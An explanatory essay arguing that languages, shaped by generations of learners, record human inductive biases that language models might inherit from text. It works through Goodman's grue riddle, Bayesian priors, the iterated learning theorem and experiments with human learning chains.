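# Language as a culturally evolved store of human inductive biases

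## The argument that text carries human biases to machines

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the data. Research on cultural evolution, the study of how languages, tools and customs change as people hand them on, suggests that human languages carry traces of people's many inductive biases, because each generation has to learn its language from the last and forms that learners find unnatural tend to drop out. If so, a large body of text holds information about how people generalise as well as about what they know. A language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text, might then learn human ways of categorising things and generalising from experience from text alone, without the innate biases and capacities that helped to produce them in people.

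### Why every learner needs a bias

Any set of examples can be continued in more than one way. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* with a puzzle in which learners see one valid string, "1,2 -> 3", and have to suggest others. One learner offers "3,4 -> 5", treating the symbols as positions on the number line. Another offers "3,4 -> 3", assuming that valid strings share characters with the example. Both guesses fit what the learners have seen. Further examples would eliminate one guess or the other, but an unlimited number of rules would still fit them all.

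The best-known form of the difficulty comes from lectures that the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave in London in 1953 and published in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (fourth edition, 1983). Suppose that every emerald examined before some time *t* was green, which seems to support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Now call a thing *grue* if it is examined before *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue. (No emerald has to change colour for this to work.) Every emerald examined so far is then grue as well as green, so "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" have exactly the same evidence. Yet the green hypothesis predicts that the first new emerald examined after *t* will be green, while the grue hypothesis predicts that it will be blue. Since anyone can coin more predicates like this, the same observations support any number of incompatible predictions.

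Limiting induction to purely qualitative predicates, whose definitions mention no particular time or place, would not exclude grue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words are basic. A thing is *bleen* if it is examined before *t* and blue, or not examined before *t* and green. A person whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "examined before *t* and grue, or not so examined and bleen", so for them the definition of green would mention a date. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, and no test of grammar or meaning favors one over the other.

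Goodman's own answer was based on how people had used the words in the past. They have often projected "green", that is, used it to predict unexamined cases, but have hardly ever projected "grue", so "green" is better *entrenched*. When two conflicting hypotheses have the same track record, the one with the better entrenched predicates overrides the other. Goodman defined a hypothesis as projectible if it has some positive instances, no negative ones and some cases still undecided, and if better entrenched hypotheses override all its rivals. If two rivals are equally well entrenched, neither is projectible. Goodman concluded that "the roots of inductive validity are to be found in our use of language".

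Howard Kahane argued in the 1960s, in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, that the theory does not solve the riddle. One gap is that a word becomes entrenched only if people are already inclined to project it, so entrenchment cannot explain why the first people to project it were inclined to do so. The theory gives a newcomer a rule for choosing among words that a community already uses.

In the essay "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine traced the inclination to a standard of similarity that is in some sense innate in animals. Green emeralds resemble one another, but a green emerald and a blue one do not, though both may be grue. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without some such standard to begin with, no animal could form a habit, because all new stimuli would be equally similar to the old one. Since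 the standard works reasonably well for prediction, Quine thought it was presumably a product of natural selection. People's standards of similarity change and multiply as they mature, and science eventually develops its own, which can be remote from how things look.

Quine's and Goodman's answers are partly compatible. If Quine is right that induction begins with innate standards of similarity, early speakers named the groupings those standards made salient. Their children then learned a vocabulary that recorded the standards, with a word for green and none for grue. A machine that lacked the standards and learned only from this record would be in the situation Goodman describes. It could follow the entrenched words without having the sense of similarity that entrenched them.

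### A bias written as probabilities

Psychologists and statisticians often write an inductive bias as a *prior*: a probability for each hypothesis before the learner sees any data. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability that the data would have if the hypothesis were true. The *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis once the learner has taken the data into account. Bayes' rule connects them:

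$$p(h \mid d) = \frac{p(d \mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(d \mid h')\,p(h')}$$

Here *h* is a hypothesis, *d* is the data, and the sum runs over every hypothesis the learner considers. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) models the Number Game, a psychological task in which participants see a few numbers between 1 and 100 that belong to a hidden concept and judge which others belong to it. In a simplified example with invented priors, a learner considers only two hypotheses: "even numbers", with 50 members and a prior of 0.9, and "powers of two", with six members (counting from 2 to 64) and a prior of 0.1. If each example is drawn at random from the concept, the number 16 has a likelihood of 1/50 under the first hypothesis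 and 1/6 under the second. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.018 and about 0.017, so after one example the posteriors are nearly equal, at roughly 0.52 and 0.48. Once the learner has also seen 8, 2 and 64, the likelihoods become (1/50)⁴ and (1/6)⁴, and the posterior for powers of two rises above 0.99.

People's judgments change in a similar way. In the data that Ellis uses, participants who have seen only 16 rate 64 as about 50% likely to belong. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they are nearly sure that powers of two belong, think another even number such as 24 might belong, and consider 23 extremely unlikely to belong.

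The hypothesis "powers of two except 32" shows what the prior contributes. It has five members, so it gives each of the four examples a probability of 1/5, and its likelihood is about twice that of plain "powers of two". Hardly anyone would guess it even though the data favour it, so learners must have given it a very small prior. In the grue case, the two hypotheses predict the observations equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their priors, and more data of the same kind will not change it.

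This does not imply that people perform these calculations or that priors are innate. A prior can come from genes, earlier experience or culture, and the formula is the same in each case. Two learners with quite different histories might have the same prior.

### Two explanations of the fit between languages and learners

Children learning a language must choose among a vast number of hypotheses, and they mostly guess right. Christiansen and Chater (2008), in *Language as shaped by the brain*, conclude from this that the way children learn and the way languages are built must be closely related. Researchers disagree about whether human learning adapted to language or language adapted to human learning.

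Noam Chomsky proposed that children are born with a *universal grammar*, a set of genetically fixed principles that are specific to language and common to all human languages. On this account, language develops in a child much as a wing develops on a chicken. In one of several versions, the genes supply principles and a set of parameters, and the child only has to find the settings for the local language. Another version reduces what is unique to language to a single operation that builds larger expressions out of smaller ones. Christiansen and Chater read all these versions as assuming that the principles are arbitrary, in that neither ease of learning nor usefulness in communication explains them.

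Pronouns are the standard example. In "John sees himself", the pronoun must refer to John, and in "John sees him" it cannot. In "John said he won", "he" can be John or someone else, but in "He said John won", "he" cannot be John. Other rules would seem to work just as well, yet these patterns appear to hold across languages, so it is natural to suspect that children bring them to language learning.

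Christiansen and Chater object that no known evolutionary process could have put the principles of universal grammar into the genes. The best defence they consider comes from Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom, who compared arbitrary rules of grammar to modem settings. Two computers can use any settings as long as they match, and natural selection might similarly favour people born with whatever rules their community happened to share. But as human groups dispersed, their languages diverged, and genes that adapted to local conventions should have given different populations different universal grammars. Languages also change too fast for genes to adapt to them. Danish and Hindi grew out of a common ancestor in under 7,000 years, whereas archaic *Homo sapiens* took roughly 100,000 to 200,000 years to become anatomically modern. Some linguists prefer the idea that universal grammar arose suddenly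 from a few lucky mutations, but Christiansen and Chater think it is too complex and specialised for that to be credible.

The objection applies only to principles that are both arbitrary and specific to language. It allows for inborn capacities that are neither, and Christiansen and Chater suppose that humans have refined older primate abilities, such as learning complex sequences and understanding what others intend.

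Christiansen and Chater propose instead that language adapted to the brain, rather than the brain to language. Learners find some words and constructions easier than others. The easier ones spread and the harder ones disappear, so over many generations a language comes to suit the people who learn it. On this view, constructions play roughly the role that genes play in biology. The survival of each depends on the others, because people learn each part of a language in light of the rest. Christiansen and Chater sort the pressures on this process into four groups.

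Perception and movement shape language. A speaker can produce only one stream of sound, and a listener retains raw sound only briefly, so messages have to come out in sequence, in a form the listener can interpret piece by piece. Noise also favours a small set of distinct sounds.

Word order, for instance, reflects limits on learning and processing. English speakers tend to put long phrases after short ones, as in "She left on the table the parcel that had come from her aunt that morning". Japanese speakers, whose language puts the main word of a phrase last, prefer to put long phrases before short ones. Both preferences arise because the favoured order reduces the load on memory.

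Thought is another source. If thoughts already have parts that combine, a language for expressing them will tend to have such parts too, and the words that last will be those whose meanings people can learn and find useful. A claim about human concepts depends most on this group, but it is the least developed of Christiansen and Chater's four, and they call the relation between language and thought extremely controversial.

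The remaining source is pragmatics, the reasoning by which listeners work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Stephen Levinson pointed out that an English speaker who wants to say that John likes John can use the word "himself". When the speaker says "John likes him" instead, the listener infers that "him" is another person. Over time, a default inference like this can become a rule of grammar. If Levinson is right, the pronoun rule, one of the best examples offered of an arbitrary innate principle, came from ordinary inference. Christiansen and Chater claim only that pragmatics explains such patterns in part, and they expect limits on processing to account for some of the rest. They acknowledge that it would take a vast programme of research to explain everything that linguists have assigned to universal grammar in this way.

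The two camps also mean different things by "language universal", which ordinarily means a pattern found in all languages, or in far more than chance would predict. For Christiansen and Chater, universals are statistical tendencies of varying strength. For example, languages that put the verb last tend to place words like "in" and "on" after the noun, while nouns and verbs occur in most languages and perhaps all. Norbert Hornstein and Cedric Boeckx, who defend universal grammar, count any property of the innate ability to acquire a language as universal. Such a property need not be visible in a survey of thousands of languages, and it might appear in only one.

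An innate principle that left no regular pattern on the surface of languages would be hard to recover from text. The pressures that Christiansen and Chater describe do leave such patterns, and since some of these pressures come from thought in general, a machine could learn about more than grammar from the patterns. This argument does not require universal grammar to be false, because an innate grammar that helped children learn languages would leave patterns in them too.

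### The inheritance argument

Together, these ideas suggest an argument that networks trained on text can acquire human conceptual structure without humans' innate endowment. The *inheritance argument*, as it is called here, has five premises.

1. Languages that pass through generations of learners come to reflect the learners' inductive biases.
2. It is possible to read those biases back from the languages.
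3. A network that lacks the biases can learn them from text.
4. The network takes them on as ways of generalising, and not only as patterns to repeat.
5. The biases include the structure of human concepts.

Several researchers have made a similar argument. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases in machines*, argue that language descriptions can store human inductive biases, and that training may distil those biases into neural networks. Their evidence comes from networks that learned to predict people's descriptions of simple grid patterns while also learning a search task, and it bears mainly on premises 2 to 4. The experiment does not involve cultural evolution, since participants wrote the descriptions for the study and could have put their own biases into them regardless of the history of English.

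Ellis comes closer to the premise about concepts, calling natural language "a vast reservoir of human concepts" that also provides a flexible way of combining them. Ellis proposes it as a practical stand-in for whatever inner language people think in, and leaves open how alike the two are. Ellis's model matched people best when its prior was fitted to human judgments, so text did not supply everything the model needed to match them that well.

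Griffiths and colleagues argue that a trained network can have entirely different inductive biases from one that starts from scratch. They also point out that the training data come from symbolic systems such as grammars and programming languages. Training on text could therefore plausibly change how a network generalises, though the new biases need not be human ones.

The premises can fail separately. Languages might reflect their learners' biases and still be a poor guide to them, because other causes can produce the same patterns. Nearly every language has a word for water, probably more because of the world people live in than because of any preference of learners. A network could still absorb this pattern, but it would have learned a fact about human surroundings or needs rather than a human bias. The pressures that Christiansen and Chater themselves list make learning biases harder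 to infer from language, since they include the shape of the vocal tract and the inferences of listeners as well as biases in learning.

Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that people acquire language from some 10 million to 100 million words, whereas large language models train on trillions of words or parts of words. They take this difference as evidence that the networks begin without human-like biases. The argument that networks inherit these biases from text assumes the same starting point, but the difference also means that networks need a vast amount of text to learn whatever biases they inherit.

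Repeating is easy to confuse with generalising. A language model will complete "emeralds are" with "green" because people have often written that emeralds are green. This is little evidence of how the model would extend an unfamiliar word from three examples. Even the Number Game's 16, 8, 2 and 64 would make a doubtful test, because textbooks discuss the game and a model may well have been trained on them.

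A network could inherit human biases about word order, and generalise by them, without learning anything about how people sort animals or tools into concepts. Quine's example of innate similarity involved colour and shape, which animals respond to without having words for them. How much of that kind of similarity speakers ever put into words is an empirical question.

All of this assumes that languages come to reflect their learners. The reason given so far is that easy forms spread and hard ones disappear, but this doesn't establish how close the match becomes or how long it takes. For some idealised learners, the closeness of the match is known exactly. Christiansen and Chater cite Simon Kirby and colleagues, who showed in 2007 that if each learner picks a grammar at random in proportion to its posterior probability, then in the long run the languages match the prior the learners started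 with.

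## Why languages passed between learners come to match their expectations

Researchers call the process behind that result *iterated learning*, which means learning from the output of someone who learned in the same way. For example, children learn English from adults who learned it as children. The standard model simplifies this to a line of learners. The first hears some utterances, infers a language that could have produced them, and speaks it. The second learns from what the first said, the third learns from the second, and so on.

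### From simulations to a theorem

*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) recounts how several researchers simulated this process on computers in the late 1990s. Each simulated agent learned to pair strings of letters with meanings by observing a sample of another agent's pairs, then produced pairs for the next agent to learn from. The first language in each simulation was random, with an unrelated string for every meaning. Over the generations the languages became *compositional*, which means that the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. For example, anyone who knows "cyan" and "pentagon" can understand "cyan pentagon" without having heard the phrase before.

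Kirby attributes this to a *bottleneck*, meaning that no agent observed the whole language. An agent who had never come across the string for some meaning could work it out from other examples if it followed a pattern, but not if it was arbitrary. Patterns therefore survived better than exceptions. Up to a limit, the less each agent observed, the faster compositionality developed.

Some of the agents were neural networks and others built explicit grammars, so the result did not depend on one kind of learning. But the programmers might still have unintentionally built a preference for compositionality into each algorithm, and it was hard to tell exactly what preferences a given network started with. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, avoided this problem by studying learners who follow Bayes' rule. Such a learner's prior contains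 all of its biases, so one can study exactly how the prior affects the resulting languages.

### How the proof works

In the simplest case each learner is a *sampler*, who picks a language at random in proportion to its posterior probability. A sampler who considers a language 80% likely adopts it 80% of the time. (Chains of *maximisers*, who always adopt the most probable language, behave differently.)

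Each learner hears only the previous one. The language a learner adopts therefore depends on the earlier history of the chain only through the language of the teacher. A sequence with this property is a *Markov chain*, and to predict its course one needs only the probability of moving from each language to each other language in a single generation. If the teacher speaks language *j*, the probability that the learner adopts language *i* is

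$$q_{ij} = \sum_{d} p(i \mid d)\,p(d \mid j)$$

That is, for each set of utterances *d* that a speaker of *j* might produce, one multiplies the probability of producing *d* by the probability that someone who hears it adopts *i*, then adds up the products. The grid of these sums for every pair of languages is the *transition matrix*.

Now imagine a large number of separate chains. A *stationary distribution* is a set of shares, one for each language, that stays the same from one generation to the next. Individual chains go on changing language, but each language gains as many chains as it loses. If θ stands for the shares, this means that

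$$\theta_i = \sum_{j} q_{ij}\,\theta_j$$

Griffiths and Kalish showed that the prior satisfies this equation. Putting the prior in place of θ on the right-hand side gives

$$\sum_{j} q_{ij}\,p(j) = \sum_{d} p(i \mid d) \sum_{j} p(d \mid j)\,p(j) = \sum_{d} p(i \mid d)\,p(d) = \sum_{d} p(d \mid i)\,p(i) = p(i)$$

The first step changes the order of the sums. The inner sum is now the overall probability of hearing *d*, which is also the denominator in Bayes' rule. Multiplying the posterior by it cancels the denominator and leaves the likelihood times the prior. Finally, the probabilities of everything a speaker of *i* might say add up to one, so only the prior remains.

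If the languages of one generation occur in the proportions that learners expect, then so do the utterances. Some learners will hear misleading utterances and adopt the wrong language, but each language gains as many learners through these mistakes as it loses, so the proportions stay the same in the next generation.

The argument so far shows only that a chain will stay at the prior once it has reached it. A chain is sure to approach the prior if the process is *ergodic*, which roughly means that the chain can get from any language to any other in some number of generations and does not follow a fixed cycle. An ergodic process with a finite number of languages has exactly one stationary distribution, and it approaches that distribution whatever the first language is. Griffiths and Kalish point out that the first language is only a single piece of information, whereas the prior affects every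 learner in the chain.

Statisticians use Gibbs sampling to draw from a complicated probability distribution by redrawing each variable in turn, given the current values of the others. A chain of samplers does the same with two variables, drawing a language given the utterances and then utterances given the language, so the convergence proofs for Gibbs sampling also apply to it.

### An example with two languages

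Suppose there are only two languages, and learners give language 1 a prior probability of 0.7 and language 2 a prior probability of 0.3. Speakers of each language produce its favoured signal with probability 0.9 and the other language's favoured signal with probability 0.1. Each learner hears one signal.

A learner who hears language 1's signal compares 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for language 1 with 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for language 2, so the posterior for language 1 is 0.63/0.66, or about 0.955. If the learner hears language 2's signal instead, the products are 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the posterior for language 1 is 0.07/0.34, or about 0.206.

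If the teacher speaks language 2, the learner hears language 1's signal 10% of the time and language 2's signal the other 90%. The probability that the learner switches to language 1 is 0.1 × 0.955 + 0.9 × 0.206, or about 0.281. The same calculation gives about 0.120 for a switch from language 1 to language 2. The shares stop changing when equal numbers of chains switch in each direction, which happens when language 1's share is 0.281/(0.281 + 0.120), or 70%, the same as the learners' prior probability for language 1.

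If speakers produce their favoured signal with a probability of only 0.6, the two switching probabilities rise to about 0.676 and 0.290. Language 1's share still settles at 0.676/(0.676 + 0.290), or 70%, but the chains reach it faster. The table gives the percentage of chains with language 1 when all of them began with language 2.

| Generations after the first speaker | Favoured signal 90% of the time | Favoured signal 60% of the time |
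|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1% | 67.6% |
| 2 | 44.9% | 69.9% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 64.6% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 69.6% | 70.0% |

Clear signals slow the process because they help learners identify their teacher's language correctly. If the signals were perfectly reliable, no learner would switch, so the first language would last forever. The process would then not be ergodic, and the prior would have no effect.

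Hearing more signals has the same effect as hearing each signal more clearly. If each learner hears ten signals at the original reliability of 0.9, the probability of switching from language 2 to language 1 falls to about 0.0015. The share of language 1 still ends up at 70%, but it takes about 320 generations to get halfway there. At 25 years per generation, that is 8,000 years, longer than Danish and Hindi took to develop from their common ancestor.

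Real children hear far more than ten utterances, which slows change, so many features of real languages may not have reached the state the theorem describes. Kirby equates the stationary distribution with language universals, but assumes that language is old enough that no trace of the first language remains. Features that children rarely hear, or that utterances leave in doubt, change fastest, so they should match learners' expectations most closely.

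Griffiths and Kalish also simulated a larger case with 260 languages, four of them compositional and 256 that matched words to meanings arbitrarily. When the learners gave the compositional languages a combined prior of 0.5, chains of samplers used them about half of the time. When the combined prior was 0.01, they rarely appeared. The number of utterances each learner heard affected how long a language lasted, but not how common it was in the long run. Among samplers, then, compositional languages become common only if the prior favours them, and a bottleneck on the number of utterances does not change this. The earlier simulations may have come out differently because many of their algorithms were closer to maximisers.

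### What the theorem assumes

Languages match the prior exactly only if all learners consider the same languages, have the same prior, and use the true likelihoods, which means knowing how speakers of each language talk. Suppose that in the two-language example people produced their favoured signal only 60% of the time, while learners believed they did so 90% of the time. Learners would then put too much trust in a single signal, and language 1 would settle at about 59% instead of 70%.

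For this to happen, learners must choose each language in proportion to its probability, rather than always choosing the most likely one. Griffiths and Kalish support this assumption with experiments in which people make choices this way, but they note that researchers had not studied the question in depth for language learning.

Each learner has one teacher, from the previous generation. The theorem also holds for a very large population in which newcomers learn from a randomly chosen member, and in that case each language's share of speakers converges to its prior probability. But each newcomer must still have only one teacher, and no language can give its speakers an advantage, such as better communication. The last assumption is that the process is ergodic.

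Real language learning breaks most of these assumptions to some degree. According to Kirby, later models have varied how learners choose, the number of learners and the structure of the meanings. In most of these models, the prior influences the stationary distribution but does not match it exactly. The first premise of the inheritance argument requires only the weaker claim that languages come to reflect learners' biases. An exact match would matter for calculating the biases from the languages.

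### Chains of people

Testing the theorem on people is easier with a task for which psychologists already know what learners prefer. People learn how one quantity depends on another most easily when the two rise together in a straight line. In one experiment, 288 psychology students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette had to predict the height of a vertical bar from the width of a horizontal one. After 50 training trials with the correct answers, they made 50 predictions without feedback. These predictions became the training examples for the next student, who did not know where they came from.

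There were 32 chains of nine students. The first student in each chain learned a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or a random set of pairs. In 28 of the chains, including some that began with random pairs, the students settled on a rising line within a few generations. Three chains ended with a falling line, and one had not settled by the ninth generation. The starting point therefore made little difference, as the theorem predicts. The three exceptions may have occurred because people's prior gives falling lines some weight, but 32 chains are too few to measure how much.

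*Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* suggests another explanation of such results. Participants may have forgotten what they saw and produced rising lines because those were the natural guess, not because they were easier to learn. This is only a weak objection to the theorem, because a Bayesian learner who remembers nothing has only the prior to go on. But it means that a chain can reveal what people do when memory fails as well as what they find easy to learn.

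Categories are closer to the concepts that the inheritance argument is about. In *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006) used pictures of eight amoebae, whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small. Each "species" contained four of the eight. The 70 possible species fall into six types. In the simplest type, one feature defines the species, such as having a round nucleus. In the type that earlier studies had found hardest to learn, no two members share more than one feature.

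On each trial, the participant saw two members of a species and chose one of the 15 possible species that contained both. On a later trial, the computer showed two random members of the chosen species. Each chain ran for ten rounds within one person, so this was not cultural transmission, but the same mathematics applies. Whichever type a chain began with, participants soon chose one-feature species most of the time. The researchers estimated a combined prior of 0.69 for one-feature species and 0.14 for the type defined by two features.

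In a second experiment, participants saw three members and had only five species to choose from. The estimated priors were similar, at 0.65 and 0.20, but the chains changed much more slowly and had not fully converged after ten rounds. As in the two-language example with clearer signals, more informative data slowed convergence without changing the end result.

The Bayesian model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with participants' choices in both experiments. The researchers estimated the priors from those same choices, which makes the correlation less impressive, although they did not fit the priors to the course of the chains. They also excluded 48 of the 117 participants in the first experiment because their answers looked random. Contrary to earlier research, a single species of the supposedly hardest type had a higher estimated prior in both experiments than a single species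 of any of three types that people usually learn more easily. The researchers suspect that the symmetry of the hardest type was easier to see because all the options were on the screen and participants had nothing to memorise. If so, the prior in such an experiment depends on the task as well as on the person.

### Weak biases that add up

A bias can be too weak to notice in one learner and still determine the language that a chain of learners ends up with. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, taught 30 students two names for each of six objects. Each object appeared ten times, with its two names split in ratios from 10:0 to 5:5. The students then chose between the two names ten times for each object. On average they stayed close to the proportions they had heard. For example, they chose a name they had heard three times out of ten an average of 3.6 times.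 Only six of the 30 students used just one name for each object.

Reali and Griffiths then ran the same task in ten chains of five students each. By the fourth generation every object in every chain had only one name.

Their model shows how both results can be true. It describes a learner's prior for the probability of using the first name with a single number, α/2. When this number is below 1, the prior favours languages that nearly always use the same name. After hearing the first name *x* times out of *N*, the learner's average estimate of its probability is

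$$\frac{x + \alpha/2}{N + \alpha}$$

The value of α/2 that best fitted the chains was 0.026. A learner with this prior who hears a name three times out of ten will estimate its probability at 0.301 on average, almost the same as the proportion heard. The prior matters more once a name has dropped out. A learner with this prior who has heard only one name in ten trials has a 98% chance of using only that name in the next ten, compared with 52% for a learner who starts out thinking all proportions equally likely. Random variation from one learner to the next eventually eliminates one of the names, and the prior makes that name unlikely to return.

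Whether information becomes regular as it passes along a chain depends on what people expect. Reali and Griffiths tested this with ten more chains, in which participants watched ten coin flips and then predicted ten more. The first participant in each chain saw one side come up nine times, because the experimenter secretly switched to a coin with two heads or two tails. In nine of the ten chains, the predictions moved towards an even split. In the other, the first participant predicted ten tails and later participants kept making extreme predictions.

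### Artificial languages

Kirby, Cornish and Smith ran two experiments in 2008 that were closer to real language. In the first, as Kirby describes it, participants learned an "alien" language with names for 27 scenes, each showing one of three shapes in one of three colours making one of three movements. The names began as random strings of syllables. Participants saw about half of the scenes with their names and then had to name all 27, and their answers became the language for the next participant. The experiment had four chains of ten people.

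The researchers expected the languages to become compositional, as they had in the simulations. The languages did become much easier to learn, but mainly by losing words. Some ended up with only two words for all 27 scenes. The remaining words divided the scenes systematically, for instance by movement regardless of shape and colour.

In the second experiment, the researchers removed duplicate names before passing the language on, so participants never learned the same word for two scenes. This time compositional structure did develop. In one language that Raviv and Arnon (2018) describe in *Systematicity, but not compositionality*, words for blue things began with "l-" and words for grey things with "n-", while the ending "-plo" meant bouncing and "-pilu" meant spiralling.

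The first experiment is good evidence that learners' preferences shape a language, but it shows equally well that real languages have other influences, since no community gets by with two words. The obvious missing influence is the need to communicate. Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019), in *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, found that people who communicated with one another could develop compositional languages within a single generation. Leaving communication out can also be useful. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* describes chains without communication, designed to isolate what learners contribute to colour vocabularies.

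### What chains of adults can show about innate biases

The participants in all these experiments were adults, or nearly so, and already spoke a language. The chains reveal whatever biases people bring to the task, including learned ones. In the coin experiment, for example, people presumably expect an even split because they have experience with coins. Griffiths and Kalish likewise include memory limits and knowledge from other areas of life in the prior, along with any innate constraints on language.

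Experiments with artificial languages risk circularity. Participants may prefer compositional languages because their own language is compositional. Raviv and Arnon point out that such a preference would be partly a product of language evolution, not a cause of it.

Kirby simulated agents that had never known another language and preferred languages with short descriptions. Chains of these agents ended up with one word for everything if they only learned the language, and with a compositional language if they also had to communicate. A general preference for simplicity would therefore be enough to explain the similar results of earlier experiments with people, but those people could still have been relying on the languages they already knew.

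Gestures offer better evidence, because hearing people who know no sign language have no existing system of signs to rely on. Kirby reports that their native language has little or no influence on the order in which they express things when they improvise gestures. In one experiment, people made up gestures for films of a ball that moved along one of four paths in one of four manners, such as rolling or spinning. They nearly always showed path and manner at the same time. As new participants learned the gestures from earlier participants, some chains of learners began to express manner first and then path. Path and manner also became separate in Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created after schools brought them together. The separation appeared when later groups of children learned the language from the first group. The children in Nicaragua had no earlier language to copy,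 so it is harder to attribute this structure to one.

The first premise does not depend on whether a bias is innate or acquired, since either kind could shape a language. But the distinction matters for the conclusion that networks can get from text what is partly innate in people. If people learned a bias from their own language, finding it in text shows only that the language has preserved it.

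### Chains of children

Culbertson and Schuler (2019) note that adults are not the primary learners of language. Children have also had less time to absorb the habits of their first language, so Raviv and Arnon compared the two groups directly. In four experiments, 240 children, most of them between seven and twelve, and 190 adults learned names for 12 cartoon aliens. The children could all read Hebrew, so they already knew a lot about language, but they had less explicit knowledge of it than the adults. Each chain had ten participants, each of whom learned eight or nine of the names and then had to produce all 12.

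When the researchers allowed several aliens to share a name, children's and adults' languages lost words and became easier to learn at about the same rate. With the simpler set of aliens, which differed only in type and movement, both groups' languages also became more systematic. Even so, 54% of the adults' languages had a significantly non-random structure, compared with 18% of the children's.

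The groups differed more when the researchers removed duplicate names. With the simpler aliens, the adults' languages became both easier to learn and more structured over the generations. One chain developed a fully compositional language by the eighth generation and kept it unchanged to the end. The children's languages did not improve on either measure, even though they had an extra round of training. Of the children's mistakes, 96% resembled names they had heard, so they were not just answering at random.

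This could mean that children have a weaker bias towards compositional structure and that adults get part of their bias from experience. But the children also learned the languages less well, and a learner who cannot remember the names has little chance to notice or extend a pattern in them. Raviv and Arnon could not separate these explanations. Training lasted only a few minutes, whereas children have years to learn a real language, so the experiments may have underestimated what children would do with more practice.

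If children and adults do have different biases, this conflicts with the assumption that all learners share one prior. Children do most of the learning in real communities, but they learn largely from adults, whose innovations also spread more easily than children's. The resulting languages could reflect the biases of both groups without matching those of either.

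## Why common patterns do not reveal how strong a bias is

The second premise of the inheritance argument is that learners' biases can be inferred from their languages. If everyone were a sampler, counting the languages would, in principle, reveal the prior. This method fails for *maximisers*, who apply Bayes' rule just as samplers do but then always adopt the language with the highest posterior probability.

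### Learners who always pick the likeliest language

Suppose the learners in the two-language example, with priors of 0.7 and 0.3, are maximisers who each hear one signal. When speakers produce their language's favoured signal 90% of the time, a sampler who hears language 2's signal still adopts language 1 about a fifth of the time, but a maximiser always adopts language 2. Maximisers therefore switch languages only when the teacher produces the other language's signal, which is equally likely in both languages. Each language ends up with half of the chains, so the final distribution does not show that the learners favour language 1.

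When signals are only 60% reliable and learners have a prior of 0.7 for language 1, a learner who hears language 2's signal compares 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for language 1 with 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for language 2, and still adopts language 1. Every learner therefore speaks language 1 after one generation. The same happens with any prior above 0.6, so priors of 0.61 and 0.99 produce the same pattern.

A slight bias can have a large effect when the evidence is balanced. Suppose that signals are again 90% reliable, but each learner hears two, and language 1 has the higher prior. The learner follows the signals if they agree. If they disagree, the likelihoods cancel out and the learner adopts language 1, however small its lead. A speaker of language 2 produces at least one wrong signal 19% of the time, and the learner then adopts language 1. A learner taught by a speaker of language 1 adopts language 2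 only if both signals are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. Language 1's share therefore settles at 0.19/(0.19 + 0.01), or 95%, whether its prior is just above 0.5 or as high as about 0.988.

The table gives language 1's long-run share of the chains.

| Prior for language 1 | Samplers | Maximisers, one signal, 90% reliable | Maximisers, two signals, 90% reliable | Maximisers, one signal, 60% reliable |
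|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 51% | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.61 | 61% | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.85 | 85% | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A pattern can also arise when learners have no preference for it. If the two languages have equal priors, but speakers of language 1 produce their signal 90% of the time and speakers of language 2 produce theirs only 60% of the time, maximisers who hear one signal end up speaking language 1 in 80% of chains. Speakers of language 1 signal more clearly, so fewer of their learners infer the wrong language.

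These effects also occur with more than two languages. Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, gave learners three languages with priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Maximisers used each language a third of the time when they heard one signal each, and about 83%, 15% and 3% of the time when they heard two.

### Weak biases and strong universals

In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths studied maximisers in a model of regularity. Each language in the model assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, much as a verb might form its past tense in one of four ways, so there are 256 possible languages. Four of them are fully regular, with every meaning in the same class, and 24 are fully irregular, with every meaning in a different class.

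The learners' prior leaned only slightly towards regularity. Any one fully regular language was about 1.7 times as probable as any one fully irregular one, and the four regular languages together had a prior probability of 2.3%. Speakers used the wrong class 5% of the time. In the long run, the four regular languages had a combined share of 58% when each learner heard ten examples, 70% with six and 84% with three. With ten examples, a fully regular language was more than 4,000 times as common as a fully irregular one.

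The effect is greatest when learners hear few examples, because they have more gaps to fill. A learner who hears three examples has no evidence about at least one of the four meanings. A sampler would spread its guesses for that meaning almost evenly over the possible classes, while a maximiser picks the regular option every time, even if it is only slightly more probable. The maximisers' languages therefore favour regularity much more strongly than the prior does, unlike the languages in Reali and Griffiths's model of names for objects.

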